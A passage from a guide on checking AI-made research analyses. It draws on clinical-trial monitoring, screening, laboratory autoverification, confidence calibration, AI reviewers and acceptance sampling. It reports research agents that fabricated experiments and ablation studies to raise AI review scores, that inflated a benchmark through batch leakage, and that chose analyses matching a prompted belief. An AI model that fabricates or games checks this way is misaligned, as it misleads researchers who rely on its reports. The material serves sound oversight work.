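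Sheetz and colleagues also sorted 1,376 major or critical findings from drug companies' own audits by cause. About 11% related to comparing data with records, and about 39% related to monitors reading the records to judge whether staff followed the trial's rules. Someone checking an AI-made analysis can likewise either confirm that the numbers in the report match the agent's output or read the log to see whether the agent did what it was supposed to do.

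### Whether the risk signals predicted errors

Lighter checking is safest when the items that get it contain fewer or less harmful errors. In *Generating evidence on a risk-based monitoring approach in the academic setting*, researchers in Switzerland looked back at 43 studies that used ADAMON's risk classes. Monitors found fewer problems in the high-risk studies than in the others, possibly because stricter legal requirements meant the high-risk studies were better prepared.

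The classes are still a useful guide to how much harm an error could do, but a group that rates its results by stakes shouldn't assume it has also found the ones most likely to be wrong.

Warning signs in the incoming data were somewhat better for finding errors. In TEMPER, a study of three British cancer trials that Klatte also reviews, researchers used these signs to choose hospitals to visit, then paired each visit with one to a similar hospital that had fewer of them. Monitors found new major or critical problems on 88% of the 42 visits to flagged hospitals and 81% of the 42 other visits, a difference that could easily be chance. When the researchers excluded problems with renewing patients' consent, which were often minor, the figures were 86% and 60%. The difference was clearer in a smaller study, with serious problems at 11 of the 12 hospitals flagged by statistical checks and 2 of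 the 9 comparison hospitals.

How useful the signals appeared in TEMPER depended on what counted as an error. Even on the more favourable count, most of the unflagged hospitals had serious problems. Monitors could use the signals to decide which hospitals to visit first, but couldn't assume that the unflagged ones were free of serious problems.

### Re-reading a tenth of negative smears

A cervical smear is a slide of cells that a laboratory worker examines under a microscope for cancer or changes that can lead to it. A slide wrongly read as negative is dangerous because the patient may get no further tests until the disease has advanced.

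US federal regulations require laboratories to re-read slides from at least 10% of the cases that these workers judge negative. These must include cases drawn at random and cases from patients with a higher than average chance of cervical cancer. A qualified person must complete the second reading before the laboratory reports those results. Under official guidance, the first readers should not know which slides will be re-read, because they might take more care with those.

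This spares the laboratory a second reading of up to nine in ten negative cases. It also limits what the second reading can find, because a random tenth of the slides will contain on average only a tenth of the missed cancers. (A later section covers the mathematics.) Adding slides from high-risk patients raises the yield by an amount that depends on how well a patient's history predicts a missed abnormality. The second reader can also overlook the abnormality.

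The regulation sets only a minimum number of slides to re-read, so a laboratory can follow it exactly and still miss most of its false negatives. Because the same minimum applies to every laboratory, compliance doesn't show whether re-reading 5% would have worked as well or 30% would have saved more lives. So the 10% figure is a poor model for a research group that wants to catch individual errors.

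The mixed sample is more worth copying, because the random cases can be used to audit the first readers, and including high-risk cases puts some of the effort where cancer is more likely. A laboratory has to count the two kinds of case separately to get a usable error rate.

### Releasing blood tests by rule

Hospital laboratories produce far more test results than their staff can examine carefully. According to *Combined strategy of knowledge‐based rule selection and historical data percentile‐based range determination*, technologists who review many reports quickly get tired and make mistakes. Many laboratories therefore use autoverification, in which software sends results that pass a set of rules straight to the patient's record and holds the rest for a person to review.

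Under these rules, the software may hold a result that lies outside set limits, differs sharply from the same patient's previous result, or comes from a sample with signs of interference. According to *Designing and validating an autoverification system of biochemical test results*, the rules have to deal with errors such as clotted or damaged samples, the wrong kind of tube, and samples swapped between patients.

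*The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* reports that one laboratory's software released 71.1% of individual test results without human review, but only 21% of tubes. A tube of blood usually supplies several tests, and it passes only if the software releases every result. *Design and evaluation of a LIS-based autoverification system for coagulation assays* reports that in another laboratory, four blood-clotting tests each passed more than 90% of the time, but only about 79% of 83,699 samples passed every check.

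The same arithmetic applies to an AI-written report. If it contains 20 results and each independently has a 93% chance of passing the automated checks, the whole report will pass only 23% of the time. A group that holds back every report with any flagged result will save much less work than the 93% pass rate suggests. It can save more by having a person look only at the flagged results, provided that nothing else in the report depends on them.

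A release rate measures how much work the rules save, not how many wrong results they let through. If someone swaps the samples of two patients with ordinary sodium levels, both results will probably pass. A held result isn't necessarily wrong either, because a very sick patient can have an extreme value. A laboratory would need to audit released results at random to estimate their error rate. High release rates alone are not evidence that a similar system would be safe for research.

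Laboratories also have advantages that few research groups share. They run the same tests thousands of times, know what values to expect, and can often compare a result with the patient's last one. A doctor who gets an implausible result can order another test. But an agent's estimate of how a drug affects a newly defined group of patients has no normal range or earlier value to compare it with.

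### One radiologist or two

The closest parallel to sorting AI output is the MASAI trial, in which AI sorted mammograms. In Sweden's breast screening programme, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The trial randomly assigned 105,915 women either to this standard reading or to reading with AI support.

In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read those with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*). About 90% went to a single reader (*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*). For every 100 mammograms, 90 read once and 10 read twice would take 110 readings instead of 200, a cut of 45%, close to the measured reduction of 44.2%.

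The radiologists in the AI group found more cancers with fewer readings. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that they detected 6.4 per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and that false positives did not rise significantly. The ratio of the two detection rates was 1.29 (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.51).

To learn how many cancers the readers missed, the researchers had to wait and count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one. Gommers and colleagues published those results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Interval cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Screening caught 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group. It correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups, according to *European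 Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

Together, these figures imply about 1.6 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.8 without it. Radiologists in the AI group found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared afterwards. The other additional cancers might have been found at a later screening, or might never have caused illness. The European organisation's panel favours the first possibility, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Either way, the trial gives good evidence that halving the readings did not lead to more missed cancers.

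The trial can't show how much of this was due to the sorting, because the software also helped the radiologists read the mammograms, and the standard group didn't have that help. A hospital that used the score only to decide which mammograms needed a second reader might get a worse result. The equivalent for a research group would be an AI model that flags a suspicious analysis and also shows the checker which line of code to look at.

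### How far this supports sorting AI-made analyses

The evidence is strongest for moving from heavy checking to lighter checking. A radiologist still looked at every mammogram in MASAI, and ADAMON's monitors still confirmed consent for patients they didn't otherwise check, so neither trial tested the effect of no checking at all. ADAMON also excluded the highest-risk trials. A group could reasonably cite these studies to justify replacing full independent checks with spot checks for its less important results, but not to justify leaving those results unchecked or only spot-checking doses.

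Most research also lacks the repetition that made these measurements possible. MASAI's software repeated one task on the same kind of image, and even with about 106,000 women the trial was too small to establish a 12% difference in interval cancers. A group whose agents produce a few hundred analyses a year, on different questions and data, could not test a risk score to that standard. At best, it could test a score on the parts of the work that recur.

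Many errors in medical screening are eventually discovered, because a missed cancer usually grows until somebody diagnoses it. In a clinical trial, an auditor can compare the database with the patient's own record. But if an AI agent reports only the one subgroup in twenty that passed a significance test, later events may not expose the mistake, and other researchers may spend years building on it. A group that checks such results less will see no increase in known errors, even if the real number has gone up.

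A mistake in cleaning a dataset can also spoil every analysis of it, including those that look unimportant and would get the lightest check, whereas a misread mammogram doesn't affect the next reading. The ADAMON monitors checked everything for one patient at a hospital, which is a sensible precaution against mistakes that spread this way. A research group could likewise check everything behind one result from each dataset.

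The trials also suggest where lighter checking is most likely to fail. Eligibility errors and unreported adverse events became more common, or seemed to, when monitors read fewer records. To find either problem, a person has to compare the data with something outside it. In an AI-made analysis, the equivalents are patients who should not be in the dataset and analyses that the agent ran but left out of its report. A group that cuts its checks could still keep a short check for these faults on every result, as the OPTIMON team did with consent forms.

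A group with enough routine work could run its own small version of ADAMON. It would randomly assign analyses of one type to either a full independent check or a spot check, and correct any errors found. A statistician who didn't know which check each analysis had received would then redo a random sample from each set and count the remaining errors. This would use expert time that the group is trying to save, and a small comparison could detect only a large difference. But it would measure the errors left in the group's own work, which trials of mammograms or hospital visits can't do.

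## How can likely errors be found before a person checks?

An expert with limited time catches more errors by checking the results most likely to be wrong, but she needs a way to identify them that takes less work than checking them. The Swiss study of trial monitoring suggested that the stakes of a result may not indicate how likely it is to be wrong. To find likely errors, a group can look at the kind of claim, the model's confidence, whether repeated runs agree, and what an AI reviewer finds.

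### The type of result

In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) measured how often different kinds of statement by a research agent were wrong. The agent, also called Kosmos, is from the company Edison Scientific. A scientist gives it a dataset and an objective, and it analyses the data and reads papers for up to 12 hours. It then writes reports in which every statement cites either code or a publication.

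The team took 102 statements from three reports and sorted them by whether they came from data analysis, the literature, or a synthesis that interpreted both. Expert scientists then tested each statement with their own analysis or literature search, without seeing the code or papers behind it. They marked it "supported" if they reached the same answer and "refuted" if they reached a different one. When an expert answered "unsure" because a statement was unclear, the team clarified it and asked again for a definite verdict.

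| Type of statement | Supported | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% | 74% to 92% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% | 64% to 92% |
| Synthesis | 11 of 19 | 57.9% | 36% to 77% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% | 71% to 86% |

Mitchener and colleagues published the percentages. The counts are the only whole numbers that match those percentages and add up to 102. The intervals come from applying Wilson's method, a standard formula for small samples, to the counts.

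If synthesis and data analysis were equally reliable, a gap this large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. But that calculation treats the statements as independent, and statements from the same report share a dataset and a line of reasoning. Three reports from one system also can't represent other agents or fields. The sample is enough to suggest reading the interpretations first, but it is too small to rank literature against data analysis. It is also too small to supply a chance of error for the expected-loss rule, because the plausible error rate for synthesis runs from 23% to 64%.

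The evaluators noticed that Kosmos tends to make claims that are too strong, and the team adds that it confuses statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. These tendencies may explain the gap. The causal wording in the hospital example was a similar mistake.

A checker who read only the synthesis statements would have found errors at nearly three times the rate of one who read only the data analysis statements. But the first checker would have missed 13 of the 21 refuted statements, which were among the more reliable types, because those types were much more common. The true number of errors may be higher, since reanalysing the same data doesn't reveal a faulty measurement.

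Where a statement appears in a report can also suggest how likely it is to be wrong. In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025) built an agent that takes a published machine-learning paper, tries to improve its method and writes a new paper. They compared three of the agent's papers with its actual code and results. Although the agent's instructions forbade making up experiments, at least two of the papers described experiments it had never run. These tended to appear in the supporting analyses, which readers check less carefully than the headline result.

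The agent could correctly reuse the original paper's citations, but it sometimes cited newly added papers in the wrong context after reading little more than their abstracts. A checker with limited time could therefore start with the new citations. Software could do some of the remaining checking by looking for a results file for each experiment the text describes.

### What a confidence score shows

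A model's confidence score is calibrated if about 80% of the results scored 80% are right, and likewise at every other level. The expected-loss rule needs a calibrated score because it multiplies the loss by the actual chance of error. A group can use an uncalibrated score to decide which results to check first, as long as the score tends to be lower for wrong results.

A confidence score can be perfectly calibrated without helping to identify which answers are wrong. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a model that always reports its average accuracy.

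*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which errors are easy to find without the confidence score. Every answer gets a confidence of 0.8, and 80% are right, so the score is calibrated. The other 20% all confuse minutes with hours, and anyone who looked at the units would find every error.

A score's average squared error has three parts. The first is noise that no available information could predict. The second comes from useful information that the score leaves out, such as the units. The third comes from the gap between each score and the share of results with that score that turned out to be right. Recalibration removes only this third part, by replacing each score with that share. If the model had reported 0.9 for every answer, its average squared error would be 0.17. Correcting the score to 0.8, the share of answers that were right, would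 lower the error to 0.16. Lowering it further would require information the score leaves out, such as the units.

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, tested the probabilities that recent models give to hypotheses in biology. They built 96,000 hypotheses from published data on drug responses, gene function and human genetics. A typical one is that a given drug lowers the activity of a given gene in a given cancer cell line. For each hypothesis, the researchers give the model up to 16 results from related experiments, and it estimates the probability that the hypothesis is true. They know whether it is true from an experiment they don't show the model, and half the hypotheses are true.

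Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol ranked the hypotheses fairly well, giving a true hypothesis a higher probability than a false one about 75% and 74% of the time, respectively (guessing would give 50%). But their probabilities were systematically too low, and neither model's were significantly more accurate than answering 50% every time, as measured by average squared error.

Igoe and colleagues then trained a smaller open model on hypotheses with known answers. Its best version ranked pairs correctly 82% of the time and clearly beat the constant 50% baseline. When they trained it on two of the three fields and tested it on the third, the calibration carried over but the ability to rank did not. A score that picks out weak claims in one field therefore may not do so in another. Researchers wrote the hypotheses, so the test also doesn't show how well a model judges its own finished analysis.

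In other tasks the confidence scores are too high. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that when GPT-5.6-Sol worked as a question-answering agent, its most confident answers had an average confidence of about 98%, but only about 82% of them were right. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and slightly overconfident when it was buried. Rescoring disputed answers reduced the errors, but many confident errors remained.

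A gap of this size could change the decision about whether to check a result. The drug target check in the section on stakes was worth its $2,000 cost if the chance of error was above 2.4%. A group that trusted a confidence score of 98% would put the chance of error at 2% and skip the check. If results with that score were actually wrong 18% of the time, the check would bring a benefit of $15,120.

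Task difficulty affects whether a model's confidence is too high or too low. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that confidence generally rose with accuracy but was too high on some reasoning tasks. On the easiest version of one task, models' confidence was 80.5%, but they were right 92% of the time. Applying the same correction to every task could therefore make some confidence scores less accurate.

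Agents that assess long pieces of work can be much further off. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), agents inspected finished attempts at 100 programming tasks and estimated the probability that each had succeeded. Their average estimates were 61% to 77%, depending on the model, but only 22% to 35% of the attempts had succeeded. Telling the agents to look for faults helped and took almost no extra effort, but they still gave 45% of the failed attempts at least a 70% chance of success, down from 72%.

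A group can find out whether a score works on its own results if it has already audited some at random. Suppose it has audited 200 and found 20 wrong. It sorts them by confidence and looks at the lowest 40. Chance alone would put about four of the errors there. If there are 12, checking the least confident fifth finds errors at three times the random rate. If there are five or six, the score may be useless, and the group needs more audited results before relying on it. (A later section explains how to use such a signal when drawing a sample.)

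### Agreement between runs

A group can also run the same question several times and trust the answer if the runs agree. This works well against accidental slips. If each of three runs is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong on an average of only one question in a thousand.

But the runs usually share a model, its training and the data. In the hospital example, an agent that mistakes 999 for a measurement in one run may do so in every run. If 5% of questions lead every run to make the same mistake, the runs will agree on a wrong answer at least 5% of the time, no matter how many runs there are.

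Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed a large test of this method. The 53 participants in a graduate computer science course asked models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family difficult science and mathematics questions, 50 times each. On the science questions, which had four possible answers, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's runs gave the same answer in 77% of cases. That answer was wrong in 48% of those cases.

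GPT-4.1 was wrong on about 52% of the science questions overall, and almost as often when its answers showed high agreement. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini agreed with itself less often, but its agreement was a better sign that an answer was correct. When told to reason step by step, it was wrong on 28% of its high-agreement answers. These models date from April 2025, and newer ones get more such questions right. A smaller check on three Claude models, including Opus 4.7, found similar overconfidence in the strongest one.

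Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one collection of tests and 60% in another, which is at least roughly double the rate expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, so the problem may persist as models improve.

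*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. The vote was right on 84.3% of the legal questions, compared with 90.5% for the best of the 15 models, even though at least one model answered correctly on 98.4%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

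Models also tend to make similar errors when they estimate numbers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared 15 small models' estimates of unknown quantities. Two models' errors on the same question had an average correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 after limiting the influence of extreme values. Errors were not distinguishably more alike within model families than between them, so choosing unrelated models would not have solved the problem.

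Disagreement is more informative than agreement. In Ding's data, GPT-4.1 answers with less than 80% agreement were wrong about 65% of the time. A person with little time for checking would do better to start with those answers, but the group can't treat the rest as checked.

In data analysis, runs often disagree because a question has several defensible answers. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) gave AI analysts the same data, hypothesis and quantity to estimate, but varied the model and the wording of the instructions. After an AI auditor removed the runs with clear mistakes, the remaining runs still often led to opposite conclusions about whether the data supported the hypothesis. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026), which tested a single task on one dataset, recommends doing many runs and using models from at least two providers.

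Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, studied how such differences arise. They chose four disputed questions, including whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, and gave each agent a short statement of belief favoring one side. Each agent tried 100 statistical models in ten rounds and picked one to report. Agents with opposing beliefs reached different and often opposite conclusions from the same data. On the immigration question, the agents did so even after the researchers scrambled the data to remove any real link.

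In the first round, the two sides' results were nearly identical. They diverged as the agents explored, and diverged further when the agents chose what to report. A reported result that is far from the agent's early attempts and close to what someone hoped to find may therefore be a warning sign, which any group with complete logs could check for.

Miao and colleagues propose a more formal measure, the m-value. It is the probability that another plausible analysis of the same data would give a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. To estimate it, agents run and record many analyses. The researchers applied it to a study in which 42 human teams had analysed the immigration data, and found that 13.5% of the reported analyses fell in the most extreme 5%. Each agent's analysis takes about 15 minutes and costs $1.68, so a group could afford dozens of runs for an important result.

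A low m-value is a reason to look at a result, but it doesn't show that the result is wrong. If most agents treated the hospital's four readings per patient as independent, the one agent that handled them correctly might look extreme. Any mistake that all the agents make also carries over into the m-value. Hullman's objection to robustness tests applies here too, because the m-value depends on who chose the alternatives, and a language model chose them.

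### A reviewer that proposes errors and tests them

OSVerify, an AI checker developed at Stanford by Nie, Ye and colleagues and presented in October 2026, reviews mathematical solutions in two steps. The first step examines the whole solution, splits it into parts, splits those again, and lists anything in each part that might invalidate the argument. The second step decides whether each possible error is imaginary, real but minor, or serious enough to make the solution wrong. Nie and Ye expected a model to be better at judging one specific possible error than at finding the fault in a long proof.

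The second step judges each proposed error 16 times. The solution's score is the highest share of "serious" verdicts for any one proposed error, and OSVerify rejects the solution if that score reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold means rejecting fewer correct solutions but accepting more wrong ones. Nie and Ye set it to keep false rejections within a chosen limit, such as 5% of correct solutions.

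On the hardest test, OSVerify rejected more wrong solutions than voting, in which the same model judges the whole solution 16 times and rejects it if enough verdicts are negative. The test used 94 solutions to research-level problems, 59 of them wrong and 35 correct. With false rejections limited to 5%, voting rejected 35.9% of the wrong solutions and OSVerify rejected 58.0%, or 62.3% after further training of its second step.

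To convert these rates into human work, Nie and Ye calculate how many solutions an expert has to review for each correct one that the checker keeps:

1 + (1 − p)(1 − TNR) / (p(1 − FNR))

Here p is the share of candidates that are correct, whereas in the expected-loss rule it was the chance of error. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of wrong candidates that the checker rejects, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of correct candidates that it rejects. The leading 1 counts the correct solution, and the fraction counts the wrong solutions that reach the expert with it.

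Suppose an agent produces 1,000 candidate proofs, of which 5% are correct, and the checker rejects 5% of the correct ones:

| Checker | Wrong proofs passed to the expert (of 950) | Correct proofs kept (of 50) | Reviews per correct proof kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 950 | 50 | 20 |
| Voting | 609 | 47.5 | 13.8 |
| OSVerify | 399 | 47.5 | 9.4 |
| OSVerify with training | 358 | 47.5 | 8.5 |

If each review takes four hours, OSVerify saves nearly 18 hours per correct proof compared with voting. But a proof that passes has only about an 11% chance of being correct, so a person has to check it.

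The benchmark figures are probably somewhat optimistic because the researchers picked each threshold using the same solutions on which they measured performance. With 35 correct solutions, a 5% limit on false rejections allows at most one, and one in 35 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 15%. In a fairer test on university competition problems, they set the threshold using 100 separate correct solutions. OSVerify then rejected 45 of 58 wrong solutions and 2 of 50 correct ones, while voting at its corresponding threshold rejected no solutions. They did not repeat this test on the research-level problems. On the other hand, they deliberately used fairly weak models as reviewers to imitate problems beyond a model's own ability.

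Most research groups have many correct results and a few wrong ones, unlike a group searching for a rare proof. If 50 of 1,000 results were wrong and the same rates applied, OSVerify would reject 29 wrong results and about 48 correct ones. An expert who checked those 77 would find 29 errors, compared with about four in a random 77, but would miss the 21 errors among the results that passed. Nobody has shown that the rates would hold for data analyses, where a serious error may be in the data rather than the argument.

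Nie and Ye also used OSVerify, now with stronger models, to review 11 OpenAI preprints, each of which claimed to solve a central problem in its area of mathematics. In all 11, it found substantive mistakes that OpenAI's internal models had missed, and human experts confirmed them. The main conclusions of all 11 still held after revision, so discarding every paper with a confirmed mistake would have thrown away 11 sound results. A flag should first lead to a repair or a closer check. Because every paper contained mistakes, this review can't show how often OSVerify flags a paper that has none.

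OSVerify found a mistake in another paper, on a number theory problem that had been open for over 50 years. Human reviewers and 12 rounds of review by other AI models had missed it. Repeating the same kind of review had not helped, much as extra runs don't help when they all make the same error.

### What AI reviewers miss

A reviewer can judge a mathematical proof almost entirely from its text, but can't tell from the text of an experimental paper whether the experiment took place. Miyai and colleagues found that the AI reviewers they used had no way to notice when a paper's description differed from the actual results.

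When the AI reviewer flagged too few ablation studies, which are tests that remove one part of a method to see whether it matters, their agent often hid the weakness by inventing some in the next draft. The review score then went up. Telling the agent not to invent results was not enough. Giving it detailed, well-organised summaries of the real results helped more, but it still fabricated some.

High scores did not guarantee accuracy either. For one of the original papers, the researchers picked the version they judged best after inspecting its code and results, and an AI reviewer gave it 6 out of 10. Two other versions scored 6.25 and 6.5 but contained more false numbers and claims. A group that read only papers with middling scores, as some automated research systems suggest, would have accepted the worse versions unread.

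Other faults are visible only in the code. One of the agent's tasks was to improve software that separates familiar kinds of image from unfamiliar ones. The standard test presents familiar and unfamiliar images in separate batches. The agent's code adjusted each image using the average of its batch, which gave away information about which kind the batch contained. The measured performance improved, but the method would not have worked on batches that mixed the two. Miyai and colleagues say that an expert in the field would spot this immediately, but a reviewer who saw only the paper would see just the improved result.

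Even a reviewer who knows which analysis the agent ran can miss some errors. Miao and colleagues gave an AI reviewer a summary of the data and methods behind each of their 160 reported analyses and asked whether a major error made the estimate untrustworthy. The reviewer passed 137 (86%), with similar rates for analyses on both sides of each dispute. It found no major error in most analyses because the bias came from the agent's choice of which of the 100 models to report.

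Human reviewers did little better. Three people with doctoral-level statistical training answered the same question for 40 of the analyses, and the majority passed 31. The AI agreed with the majority on 28 of the 40. If the AI passed the same share of these 40 as it did of all 160, two reviewers passing analyses at random at these rates would agree about as often. Miao and colleagues use a statistic that is less sensitive to high pass rates and call the agreement moderate. Either way, replacing the AI with a person who reads the same summary would not have solved the problem.

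People can also trick AI peer reviewers into giving higher scores, as Ananya (2026) reports in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*. A research group checking its own agents has less reason to worry about deliberate tricks, but an agent that revises its work until it passes AI review can have much the same effect.

A group can lower this risk by giving the reviewer the code, logs and result files, and by keeping one reviewer's verdicts away from the agent that writes the reports. It can also plant known faults in finished work, such as a swapped code or a description of an experiment that nobody ran, and count how many the reviewer finds. If the reviewer misses most of the planted faults of one kind, its approval doesn't justify skipping a human check for that kind of error.

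## How many results in a batch must be checked?

Flags from a model or an AI reviewer help a checker decide where to look first. They don't tell a group how many results to check when none stands out, or how far to trust the ones nobody looked at. A random sample can answer both questions. The calculations below start with the simplest case, in which all results in a batch have equal stakes, the checker draws a simple random sample, and every check gives the right verdict. (The next section deals with unequal results.)

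### What a clean sample proves

If a share r of a large batch is wrong, a randomly chosen result is right with probability 1 − r, and n such results are all right with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. To rule out an error rate of r with 95% confidence, the group needs a sample so large that a batch this bad would look clean at most 5% of the time:

(1 − r)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − r)

| Error rate to rule out | Clean checks needed |
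|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

For small r, n is about 3/r, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and the natural logarithm of 1 − r is close to −r. So after n clean checks, the highest plausible error rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Drug companies use it to calculate an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that nobody in a trial had, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

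A clean sample doesn't mean a clean batch. If 59 of 1,000 results pass, nearly 50 of the others could still be wrong.

Batch size has little effect on how many results must be checked, as long as the batch is much larger than the sample, so a fixed percentage is a poor rule. Checking 10% of 100 results and finding no errors rules out only error rates of about 25% or more. Checking 10% of 10,000 and finding none rules out rates of about 0.3% or more, which may be far more precision than the group needs.

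The expert in the first section could do 10 full independent checks a week, so 59 would take her almost six weeks. But if she checks 10 random results every week for six weeks and finds nothing wrong, she can combine the weeks and rule out an average error rate of 5% for the whole period, provided the system that produces the results hasn't changed.

If the sample does contain errors, it gives an estimate of the batch's error rate, with a range. The audit in the first section found 4 errors in 100 results. The 95% interval for the error rate is 1.6% to 9.8%, so about 14 to 88 of the 900 unchecked results may be wrong. Halving the width of that range would take about four times as many checks.

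### Rare errors

Random sampling is a poor way to catch a few particular errors. If 2 results in a batch of 200 are wrong, the chance that n checks miss both is

(200 − n)(199 − n) / (200 × 199)

The group would have to check 155 results, more than three quarters of the batch, to have at least a 95% chance of finding one or both of the two errors. It would have to check 190 if only one result were wrong, but only 51 if ten were wrong.

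The same formula applies to the laboratories that re-read a tenth of negative cervical smears. If 2 of 200 negative slides had a missed abnormality, a random sample of 20 would include at least one of them only 19% of the time.

Vets have the same problem when they want to show that a herd is free of a disease. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* points out that absolute certainty would require a perfect test on every animal. Likewise, a research group that can't tolerate a single wrong dose should check every dose instead of looking for a better sampling plan.

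### Accepting a batch with a few errors

A group that accepts a batch only when its sample contains no errors will reject many good batches. Even if only 1% of results are wrong, a sample of 59 contains at least one error about 45% of the time. Acceptance sampling, which Harold Dodge and Harry Romig developed for American telephone equipment in the 1920s, can allow for some errors in the sample. The inspector checks n items and accepts the batch if no more than c are bad.

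The probability of acceptance is the sum of the binomial probabilities of finding 0, 1, and so on up to c errors. For a plan that checks 50 results and accepts at most one error, that is

(1 − r)⁵⁰ + 50r(1 − r)⁴⁹

The table compares this plan with a stricter one and with a more lenient one from *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, a page in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards agency.

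| Error rate in the batch | Check 50, allow 0 errors | Check 50, allow 1 | Check 52, allow 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | accepted 61% of the time | 91% | 99.8% |
| 5% | 8% | 28% | 74% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 3% | 22% |

All three plans take about the same work, but the lenient one accepts three in four batches in which 5% of the results are wrong. The number of errors a group allows matters as much as the number of results it checks.

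No plan with 50 checks distinguishes well between batches with 1% errors and batches with 5% errors. NIST recommends setting one requirement for good batches and one for bad ones, then solving for the number of results to check (n) and the number of errors to allow (c). Suppose a group wants to accept at least 95% of batches with 1% errors and at most 10% of batches with 5% errors. The smallest plan that meets both requirements checks 132 results and allows up to three errors.

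Factories usually take their plans from published tables. The main international standard is ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), known as ISO 2859-1, whose third edition replaced the 1999 version in January. It isn't limited to manufactured goods, since ISO also suggests it for maintenance records and administrative procedures. But it is meant for a continuing series of batches from one producer using one process, and a buyer with several suppliers has to apply it to each separately. For a research group, a new model or a rewritten prompt probably counts as a new process. (A later section covers the standard's rules for tightening and relaxing inspection.)

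### Stopping early

A fixed plan can waste checks. If the first eight results include three errors, there is little point in checking another 124. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald devised a test in which the checker weighs the evidence after every item and stops as soon as the evidence is clear enough to decide.

To choose between error rates of 1% and 5%, the checker divides the probability of the findings so far at a 5% error rate by their probability at 1%, and updates this ratio after each check. The ratio starts at 1. Each wrong result multiplies it by 5 (0.05/0.01), and each correct one multiplies it by about 0.96 (0.95/0.99). The batch fails if the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α and passes if it falls to β/(1 − α), where α is the accepted risk of failing a good batch and β is the accepted risk of passing a bad one. With α at 5% and β at 10%, as in the 132-check plan, these limits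 are 18 and 0.105.

A batch then passes if the first 55 checks find no errors. If they find one, the batch can pass at the 95th check, provided no more errors turn up. A batch fails as soon as a second error is found within the first nine checks. On average the test takes about 85 checks if 1% of results are wrong and about 70 if 5% are, compared with 132 for the fixed plan. Batches with error rates between 1% and 5% tend to take longest, so a group may want to set a maximum number of checks.

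The checker can't get the same saving by taking an ordinary sample and deciding when to stop as the results come in. Suppose a checker plans 59 checks, finds one error, and extends the sample to 93, the number needed to rule out a 5% error rate when the plan allows one error from the start. Either plan alone would pass a batch with 5% errors at most 5% of the time. Switching between them gives the batch a second way to pass, which raises that chance to about 7.5%. Further extensions would raise it more.

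*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) extends Wald's idea to audits in which the checker also chooses what to look at next. The checker in effect bets that the system performs below a set standard on some type of case. If the system meets the standard on every type of case, no betting strategy can be expected to make money, so the chance of ever multiplying the starting stake by 20 is at most 5%. A checker whose stake does grow that much can report a failure, no matter when they stopped or why they picked those cases. The method sometimes reached a conclusion after only 20 cases. Because the checker looks for difficult cases, the results can show that the system has a weak spot but can't be used to estimate the error rate of the whole batch.

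### What to do with a failed batch

A group can check every result in a failed batch, or find the cause of the errors, fix it and run the analyses again.

NIST gives a formula for the average number of checks per batch under the first option. If a batch has N results, and the plan checks a sample of n and accepts the batch with probability P, the average is n + (1 − P)(N − n). For batches of 1,000, the plan that checks 50 and allows one error requires about 135 checks per batch if 1% of results are wrong, but about 735 if 5% are. A group whose batches usually have 5% errors would probably save time by fixing the process that produces the results.

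If full checks of failed batches find and correct every error, the average error rate across all batches after checking never exceeds about 1.6%. It is highest when about 3% of the original results are wrong, because batches with more errors nearly always fail and get corrected. An individual accepted batch can still have an error rate well above the average.

The errors in the sample may indicate which option is better. If they all come from the same fault, such as the swapped clinic codes in the hospital example, one repair will correct many results. If they have nothing in common, there may be no single cause to fix, and the group has to check every result or discard the batch.

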